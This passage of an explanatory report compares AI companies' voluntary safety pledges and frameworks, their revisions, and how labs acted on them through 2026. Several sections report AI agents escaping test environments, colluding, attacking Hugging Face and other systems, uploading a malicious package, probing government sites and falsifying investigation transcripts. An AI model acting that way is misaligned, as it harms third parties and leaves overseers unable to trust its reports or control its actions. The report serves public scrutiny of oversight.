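The administration has followed up faster than many critics expected. Trump had suggested a board of about ten people to oversee the industry. On 4 October he instead announced a Super Intelligence Force, to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The chairman's role matters because the commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and a company that falsely claims to have kept a public safety promise might be doing that.

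Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it and jointly runs a working group on the Accord. Another member, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

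According to Stan, its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The warning was stern for a voluntary scheme, but the leaders did not say what they would do to a company that reported late. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

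On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the dates that the Accord had lacked. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls.

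The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This commitment is softer than the others, even though calling a meeting is about the easiest task on the list. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish, and no requirement about what it must examine first.

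None of these dates had passed by 6 December, so it is too early to judge whether the companies will meet them. The first should be easy to check if the companies name their auditors; otherwise the public will have to rely on the companies' own statements.

### Which pledge is the strongest?

The four pledges differ most in how easily anyone can tell whether a company has kept them.

| Pledge | Companies | Precision | Who checks | What follows a breach |
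| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | Low; most have no measure of success | Nobody officially | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | High on publishing by a date; low on thresholds, which companies set themselves | Nobody officially; watchdogs count and grade the frameworks | No penalty |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | No signatories; 20 organisations in the first reports | Low, though the questionnaire is detailed | Companies describe themselves; the OECD publishes the answers | No penalty |
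| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | Medium; dates for setting up controls, but no standard for their quality | An auditor the company hires, its board and a government working group | No penalty; "morally binding" |

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, tailored to each company and publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months later on what each company has done. They point to a set of 2024 promises on sexual images as a better model, because it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their products. The Accord reflects only part of this advice. Its new dates make it more precise, but it treats Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same as OpenAI, and the published milestones don't include a public report on the results.

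The Seoul promise was easier to check than the 2023 commitments because it had a deadline and called for a public document. The Midas Project took nine days to announce which companies had fallen short. Assessing the 2023 commitments took four researchers and 480 separate judgements, and they still couldn't tell whether a company with a low score had broken its promises or just hadn't disclosed what it had done.

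But a company can keep a precise promise without making its models safer. Suppose a signatory of the Accord hires an auditor on 30 December. In March the auditor finds that the company's monitoring misses half of its agents' attempts to break out of tests. The board committee receives the report and orders improvements, but the company keeps running the agents in the meantime. It has probably met every requirement of the Accord. Under the Seoul commitments it would have to stop if the risk had passed the threshold it set for itself, but people outside the company might never learn of the auditor's finding. The two pledges would work better together if an auditor decided whether a company had reached a threshold and published the answer.

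None of the four carries a penalty, so any legal consequences have to come from other laws, such as those California is using against OpenAI. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend writing the Accord itself into federal law. Its 120 days end in February, after all the deadlines the companies accepted in December, so it will know by then which companies met them.

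## Have the companies' own safety policies become stricter or looser?

Since 2023, AI companies have added procedures to their safety frameworks and disclosed more about the risks they see. But Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fall behind, and OpenAI now allows itself weaker safeguards if a rival is less careful. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether large developers follow these frameworks, which the developers wrote and can rewrite.

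### How a safety framework works

A safety framework states which dangerous abilities a company tests for, what safeguards each one requires, and who decides whether the company can go ahead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological weapons in enough detail to follow one case from start to finish.

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human help once connected to the right equipment.

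Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model and wants to release it.

1. Staff run automated tests covering five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way past the refusals. They have decided in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold.
2. The model exceeds the score for High. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can accept them or ask for deeper evidence, such as a laboratory study.
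3. The group accepts them. Staff then list the ways someone could cause a disaster with the model, and choose safeguards for each. They can train the model to refuse, monitor users to catch those who get around the refusals, or give access only to people they trust. They must also protect the model's weights from theft.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
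5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the process.

If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It must also have working safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The word "sufficiently" is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. For example, if a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Whether the filter is good enough therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI would notice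 and ban that person. The framework sets no figure for the filter's success rate or for how quickly OpenAI must respond.

Other companies' frameworks have similar parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. A framework that commits a company to halting development under certain conditions can therefore also let the company revise that commitment.

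### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had anything similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic would have to pause if a model became capable enough to need the next level's safeguards before they were ready.

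Anthropic had qualified this promise before 2026. From October 2024, a note in its policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, days before first applying its third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required preventing theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights.

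Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's general promise to pause even if other companies did not. Anthropic now publishes a list of safeguards it plans to implement whatever other companies do, and a second list it thinks the whole industry would need to implement to keep catastrophic risk low. It does not commit to implementing the second list alone.

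Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, shows the difference between the lists. One threshold covers models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models well enough to resist well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing third safety level to more uses, and to share the most worrying threat pathways with policymakers. It expects to meet its industry recommendations for simpler weapons, but makes no such forecast for new ones.

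### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. One was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade governments or competitors to act.

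The political climate was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as models became more dangerous, but found they were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. It also believed a single company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. RAND considers its top security level, designed to withstand the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and says reaching it will likely require help from national security agencies.

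These changes rest on an argument about competition. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concluded that this could make the world less safe.

That could well be true of a long pause by one company. But any developer can make the same argument, including a careless one, and if they all do, nobody stops. The original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what other companies did. It gave Anthropic's competitors a reason to believe that at least one company would stop, which might have made it easier for them to stop too.

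### Was it a broken promise?

Time magazine reported in February that Anthropic had dropped the central pledge of its safety policy. The case for calling this a broken promise is that Anthropic had publicly promised to stop in certain circumstances, people judged the company partly on that promise, and it removed the promise when those circumstances became more likely. By its own account, the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others moved ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before having to keep it in the hardest case.

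Anthropic replies that it had always planned the policy as "a living document". It had revised the policy several times before, through a procedure that required board approval. It also announced the change openly and gave its reasons. Because it had left the higher safety levels largely undefined, it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy and kept the promise only in name, but it rejected that option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

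Anthropic is right that it followed its rules, and in that sense it withdrew the promise rather than breaking it, just as Google withdrew its weapons pledge. But a right to revise a policy applies more clearly to adding tests and improving safeguards than to removing the policy's main promise. If a company can drop a commitment that it expects to become burdensome, outsiders should treat the commitment as a statement of what the company currently intends.

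### What Anthropic added

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in one situation, when it has or is about to have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise in OpenAI's Charter applies in the opposite situation, when a careful rival is in the lead, so neither promise would require anyone to stop in a close race.

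Anthropic has also adopted commitments that apply when it can be confident that competitors are following its industry recommendations. It would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, which leaves the decision open.

The new reporting duties are more solid. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its released models and some it uses only internally. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and report noteworthy cases where it departed from the safeguards it had described. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose the same risk anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve other reports themselves.

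Anthropic also has to publish a roadmap with goals for security and safety research, and publicly grade its progress. It doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments, but says it will try not to lower a goal just because it couldn't reach it. About once a year, an outside firm will check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

The requirement for external review of the Risk Reports, which sounds like the biggest improvement, applies only in limited circumstances. Anthropic must arrange a review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The trust can also request one. In February, Anthropic said its current models did not yet require a review, although it was already running trials.

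A model counts as highly capable when it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or when automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The second test is demanding because doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, together they improve ninefold, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year.

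When a review is required, the rules for it are good. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, sees almost everything that the public version leaves out, and can publish its disagreements. Anthropic asks for the reviewer's comments within 30 days. Anthropic could easily have applied these rules to every Risk Report, which would have made up for some of what it removed.

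Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its safety policy four times in less than five months, ending with version 3.4. The revisions kept the policy's basic structure of industry recommendations, a roadmap, Risk Reports and limited external review. Anthropic still does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas and would release only those rated medium or below after safeguards. The April 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels and the limit on release, Fortune (2025) reported. The change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if safeguards brought its score down to medium. The new version replaced that defined score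 with OpenAI's own judgement of whether the safeguards are sufficient.

The most disputed addition in 2025 lets OpenAI lower its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that lowering the requirements doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

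These conditions make the clause less of a loophole than critics feared. If every developer adopted it, none could be the first to use it, because it requires that another developer has already been less careful. But one reckless company would be enough to let the others weaken their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could lower its own to 4. If the competitor then went down to 1, OpenAI could go down to 2 and still have the safer product.

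OpenAI tightened other parts of the framework in 2025. It gave AI self-improvement its own category, with a Critical threshold for a model that cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024. It also required safeguards against a model pursuing its own aims inside the company. AI Lab Watch found this much better than the old framework's single sentence on the subject, but considered the proposed safeguards inadequate.

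OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and moved nuclear risks to a list for further research. It now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that these criteria miss dangers nobody has named or learned to measure. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is also high, at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold in California's law is more than 50 people or $1 billion.

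### OpenAI's rewrite in 2026

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical, but a model reached that level while the company was still using the 2025 thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI said the same day, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that its upcoming model Astra might be one of them. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

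The halt on a Critical model ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards that such a model needs, so OpenAI sets the condition for restarting.

In September, OpenAI proposed stricter rules for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that companies in other dangerous industries have to make. For now, it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify them.

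On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers how it contains models during research, uses them internally, releases them, and handles incidents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors models in most uses, including every internal use that involves tools. The company had learned from the Hugging Face break-in that isolated test environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

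This is clearly stricter than OpenAI's practice before July, but it is less clear that the company has become stricter about when it must stop. The November policy is organised by the stages of a model's life rather than by capability thresholds. The safety posts OpenAI listed from 7 October to 9 November did not include the promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI has also begun letting outsiders work inside the company. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. Their access appears to be much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

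### Separate documents for the law

Laws in California and the EU have led both companies to write a second kind of framework. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and on 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires.

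Separating the voluntary policy from the compliance framework probably limits what regulators can enforce, because SB 53 applies to the compliance framework. If a promise appears only in a voluntary policy, California would probably have to rely on its rules against misleading statements, as it does in part of its suit against OpenAI. This may also explain why Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without evident legal difficulty.

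The law can also bring a risk back into a company's policies after the company has removed it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the EU's Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on it.

### Google DeepMind's three versions

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework described capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in biology, cybersecurity, autonomy and AI research. The company aimed to test models each time their effective compute grew sixfold. It presented the framework as exploratory and planned to have it working by early 2025.

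The second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out on 4 February 2025, the day Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It recommended a level of security for each capability threshold, and required a company committee to approve a safety case before Google released a model that had reached a threshold. It also dealt for the first time with models that might deceive their developers. But Google DeepMind added that its adoption of these measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI made its own promises conditional on competitors two months later, and was criticized much more for it.

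In September 2025, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. It also extended safety reviews to large internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework became more detailed with each version, but there was also less in it to loosen, because Google DeepMind had never promised as plainly as Anthropic did to stop even if other companies did not.

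### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Meta published its framework in February 2025, just before the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul. In it, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack, if the company couldn't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" made this threshold depend on competitors' models from the start. If a rival's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta can argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable it.

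xAI replaced its draft with a full policy in August 2025. It set numerical limits, which most companies avoid, so outsiders can at least see what it considers acceptable. One limit was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. Another was that it should be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit is so lenient that a model could lie in 49 per cent of cases and pass.

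In its framework, also from February 2025, Microsoft explicitly promises to stop developing and deploying a model if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, and not to resume until it can. In September 2026 it added a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code puts human control above capability and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than get around a rule.

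Microsoft's draft code is stricter about how models behave than about what the company does. For example, Microsoft could train a model to accept shutdown and still release it too early. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

| Company | What tightened | What loosened, or was weak from the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
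| Anthropic | Regular Risk Reports, a public roadmap, a yearly check on procedure, external review in some cases | The general promise to pause alone went in February 2026; insider theft partly excluded since May 2025 |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement thresholds and safeguards inside the company (2025); wider monitoring and embedded assessors (2026) | Fixed release limit gone; weaker safeguards allowed if a rival is less careful; persuasion no longer tracked in its main framework |
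| Google DeepMind | Security levels, safety cases, review of some internal uses, a manipulation threshold | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |
| Meta | First framework in 2025, with a promise to stop at the highest risk level | Threshold covers only attacks that its model "uniquely" enables |
| xAI | Full policy with numerical limits replaced a draft | Limit on dishonesty is very lenient |
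| Microsoft | Draft code on shutdown and human control | The code was only a draft and not yet used in training |

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from December 2025, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria fall into four groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Precise commitments scored higher than general intentions.

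The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 51 per cent if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion. The top scorer could therefore gain 17 points by copying its competitors, and a company with the median score could nearly triple it. No company could claim that these practices were impossible, because each was already in at least one of the twelve policies. The remaining 49 points would require commitments that none of the companies had made.

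Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, and they had no systematic way to look for risks they hadn't thought of. They also rarely specified the abilities at which they would pause development. By comparison, American nuclear regulators aim for fewer than one core-damaging accident in every 10,000 years of reactor operation. AI companies would struggle to calculate such a figure honestly because nobody has decades of accident records for frontier models. They could still state a target and let others judge whether their evidence supported it.

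These scores rate documents, so a careful company with a short policy could score lower than a careless one with a long policy. The standard is also severe for such a young industry, and OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. That is a reason to expect modest scores, but 18 per cent is very low for policies that lawmakers in California and Europe have based their rules on.

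At least two of the twelve companies have changed their policies substantially since the study. Anthropic would probably gain points on governance for its Risk Reports and yearly procedural check, but it would lose points for dropping the general pause, which falls in one of the industry's weakest areas. OpenAI would probably gain points for its monitoring and outside assessors, but its score on stopping would depend on what it puts in the rewritten Preparedness Framework. Microsoft's draft code would probably change its score very little, since most of the criteria concern how a company manages risk, not how its models should behave.

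## Do AI companies act on their safety policies when it is costly?

AI companies have sometimes held back work for a few weeks to follow their safety policies. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work on new models for safety reasons, and a threshold in OpenAI's policy helped cause its August pause. But AI companies had earlier failed to keep promises that demanded much less of them, and OpenAI's executives kept to a release schedule after staff warned them about poor monitoring. Nearly all the evidence about the delays comes from the companies themselves.

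### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and never came close to giving it the promised 20 per cent.

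OpenAI could reply that it had until mid-2027 to deliver and that other teams continued alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The promise set no yearly amount, so nobody could show in 2024 that the company was behind. It also covered only 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 per cent of the new total.

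When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team after ten months, it plainly stopped trying to keep its promise of computing power for the team, as people understood that promise. Keeping it would have left less computing power for products, because a chip that runs safety experiments can't train or serve a product at the same time. The evidence comes from Jan Leike, who co-led the team, and from unnamed sources, since OpenAI didn't publish how it divided its computing power.

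### Release first, report later

Writing a safety report costs very little compared with developing a frontier model. In 2023 Google and OpenAI promised the White House they would publish a report for every significant new model they released, but in 2025 they published several late or not at all.

| Model or tool | Developer | Released in 2025 | Safety report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February | About three weeks later |
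| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March, as an experimental version | A short one 22 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April | None |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | About six weeks later |

Google said it releases experimental versions to gather feedback and publishes the full report when a model is generally available. Sixty British parliamentarians rejected this explanation in an open letter in August 2025 and accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it wasn't a frontier model. Both explanations let the company decide when its promise applies.

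The companies saved time by releasing models without waiting for their safety reports. If Google had held Gemini 2.5 Pro until its report was ready, competitors would have gained three weeks. Publishing the report late left the public worse off, because a safety report is most useful before many people start relying on a model.

These cases are unusually easy to confirm because anyone can compare two dates. The law has also done more to fix this part of company conduct than any other. California's SB 53 now requires such a report by release day, and it uses a computation threshold to determine which models are covered instead of leaving that to the developer.

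### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. This is worrying for oversight in general, because companies rely on such transcripts to find out what their models did.

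After the attack, OpenAI suspended research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one by one under tighter controls. OpenAI says its new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

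Other companies besides OpenAI had similar incidents. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers download Python code, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Google has also disclosed a similar escape, according to *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The New York Times.

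Meta blamed an outside testing company, which had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic similarly told Congress in a letter that its incidents resulted from a misconfiguration and were not "evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from the letter, according to Mowshowitz, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A faulty set-up explains how a model got access to the internet, but not why it then broke into somebody's system.

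Nobody can say which company has the worst record. METR found dozens more incidents across all the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without a common definition of an incident, a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them seems more dangerous than one that does neither. OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of the cases of lost control that it later admitted to California's attorney general. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

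### The warnings OpenAI set aside

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. The New York Times, whose reporters had seen the messages, reported this on 29 September in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

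OpenAI also missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments weeks before they reached Hugging Face. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports this from the technical account of the attack that the company published in August.

OpenAI later tested whether better monitoring would have made a difference, and concluded that the safeguards it already used on its products would have prevented the attack. It also acknowledges that it hadn't monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. Most concerns that employees raise at a large company don't come true, but the two employees had identified a real gap, which OpenAI's existing tools could have closed.

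The report on the warnings is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the Preparedness Framework, although it does not show that OpenAI broke a particular clause. The framework relies on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but according to 凤凰网, employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions. Independent researchers had a similar experience to the two employees. They found flaws that exposed internal messages, computer code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and said the company at first dismissed them. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

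### What the companies delayed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced five notable delays between April and November. They differ a good deal in what stopped.

| Announced | Company | What stopped | What continued | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic | General access to Mythos | Access for about forty companies | No end date at first |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
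| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Existing products | Until OpenAI was confident in extra safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Existing products | Reports differ on whether OpenAI postponed or cancelled it |
| 30 November | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | Existing models | At least six weeks, from November to January |

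### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's August 2026 pause comes closest to being a case in which a written policy changed what a company did. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

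OpenAI's account of 18 August describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, but smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* makes clear that the company had not paused all research, training or products, so "paused AI training" is too broad a description.

It is also uncertain whether the policy caused the pause. OpenAI wrote in September that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part. In August, however, it had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The attack and the Astra results probably both contributed, since the attack showed that OpenAI's test environments were not secure and the results showed that a more capable model was about to run in them.

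The timing also makes it hard to say whether OpenAI followed its framework exactly. The framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical and continued some work on it under stricter controls. It formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, four days after restarting the largest run, and announced the same day that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. On a strict reading, then, the duty to halt began and ended on the same day. To its credit, OpenAI acted about three weeks earlier than that reading required, but it did not halt all development.

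OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring alone uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI published no figure for the cost of the pause.

A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release, but this does not show that the training runs stopped. Wijk and colleagues spent time inside the company that summer, but their investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem.

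### OpenAI's September decisions

OpenAI stopped training again within a month of restarting its largest run. On 25 September it disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond what it expected while searching US government websites. It announced the new pause hours later, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

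Three days after that disclosure, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI worried that it would take unauthorised actions along the way. The Associated Press called this a delay (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), while CBS News reported that the company had chosen not to release the model (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

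Either way, the decision meant that OpenAI missed an obvious occasion to launch the model, its annual developer conference, which opened the next day. Jain's reason was a judgement rather than a score that crossed a published threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. The decision does show that somebody at OpenAI could stop a nearly finished product, which the two employees had not managed to do earlier in the year.

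### Anthropic's refusals and delays

Anthropic's costliest known decision was its refusal in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, which threatened far more business than the contract in dispute. This case is better confirmed than any of the delays because the Pentagon announced the penalty itself. However, the limits Anthropic defended were in its terms for using Claude, not its safety framework.

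In April Anthropic announced Mythos and warned that the model could uncover thousands of unfixed flaws in all the main browsers and operating systems. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company offered the model to around forty companies instead of releasing it generally. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos on the day of the announcement, though a small leak is still much better than selling the model openly.

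Anthropic gave up sales by limiting access to Mythos, and Amodei lists the delay among choices that were good for safety and commercially costly. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost the company a lot, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. The Mythos delay could be one of those. A company that sold a powerful hacking tool to everyone might face lawsuits and government intervention, and an expensive model earns more from a few large customers if there aren't enough chips to serve everybody. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not seem to have required the delay, since none of its main thresholds covers hacking.

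Reporting on the November delay was the most confused. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also describes a delayed release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) opens with the release but then reports a delay in training.

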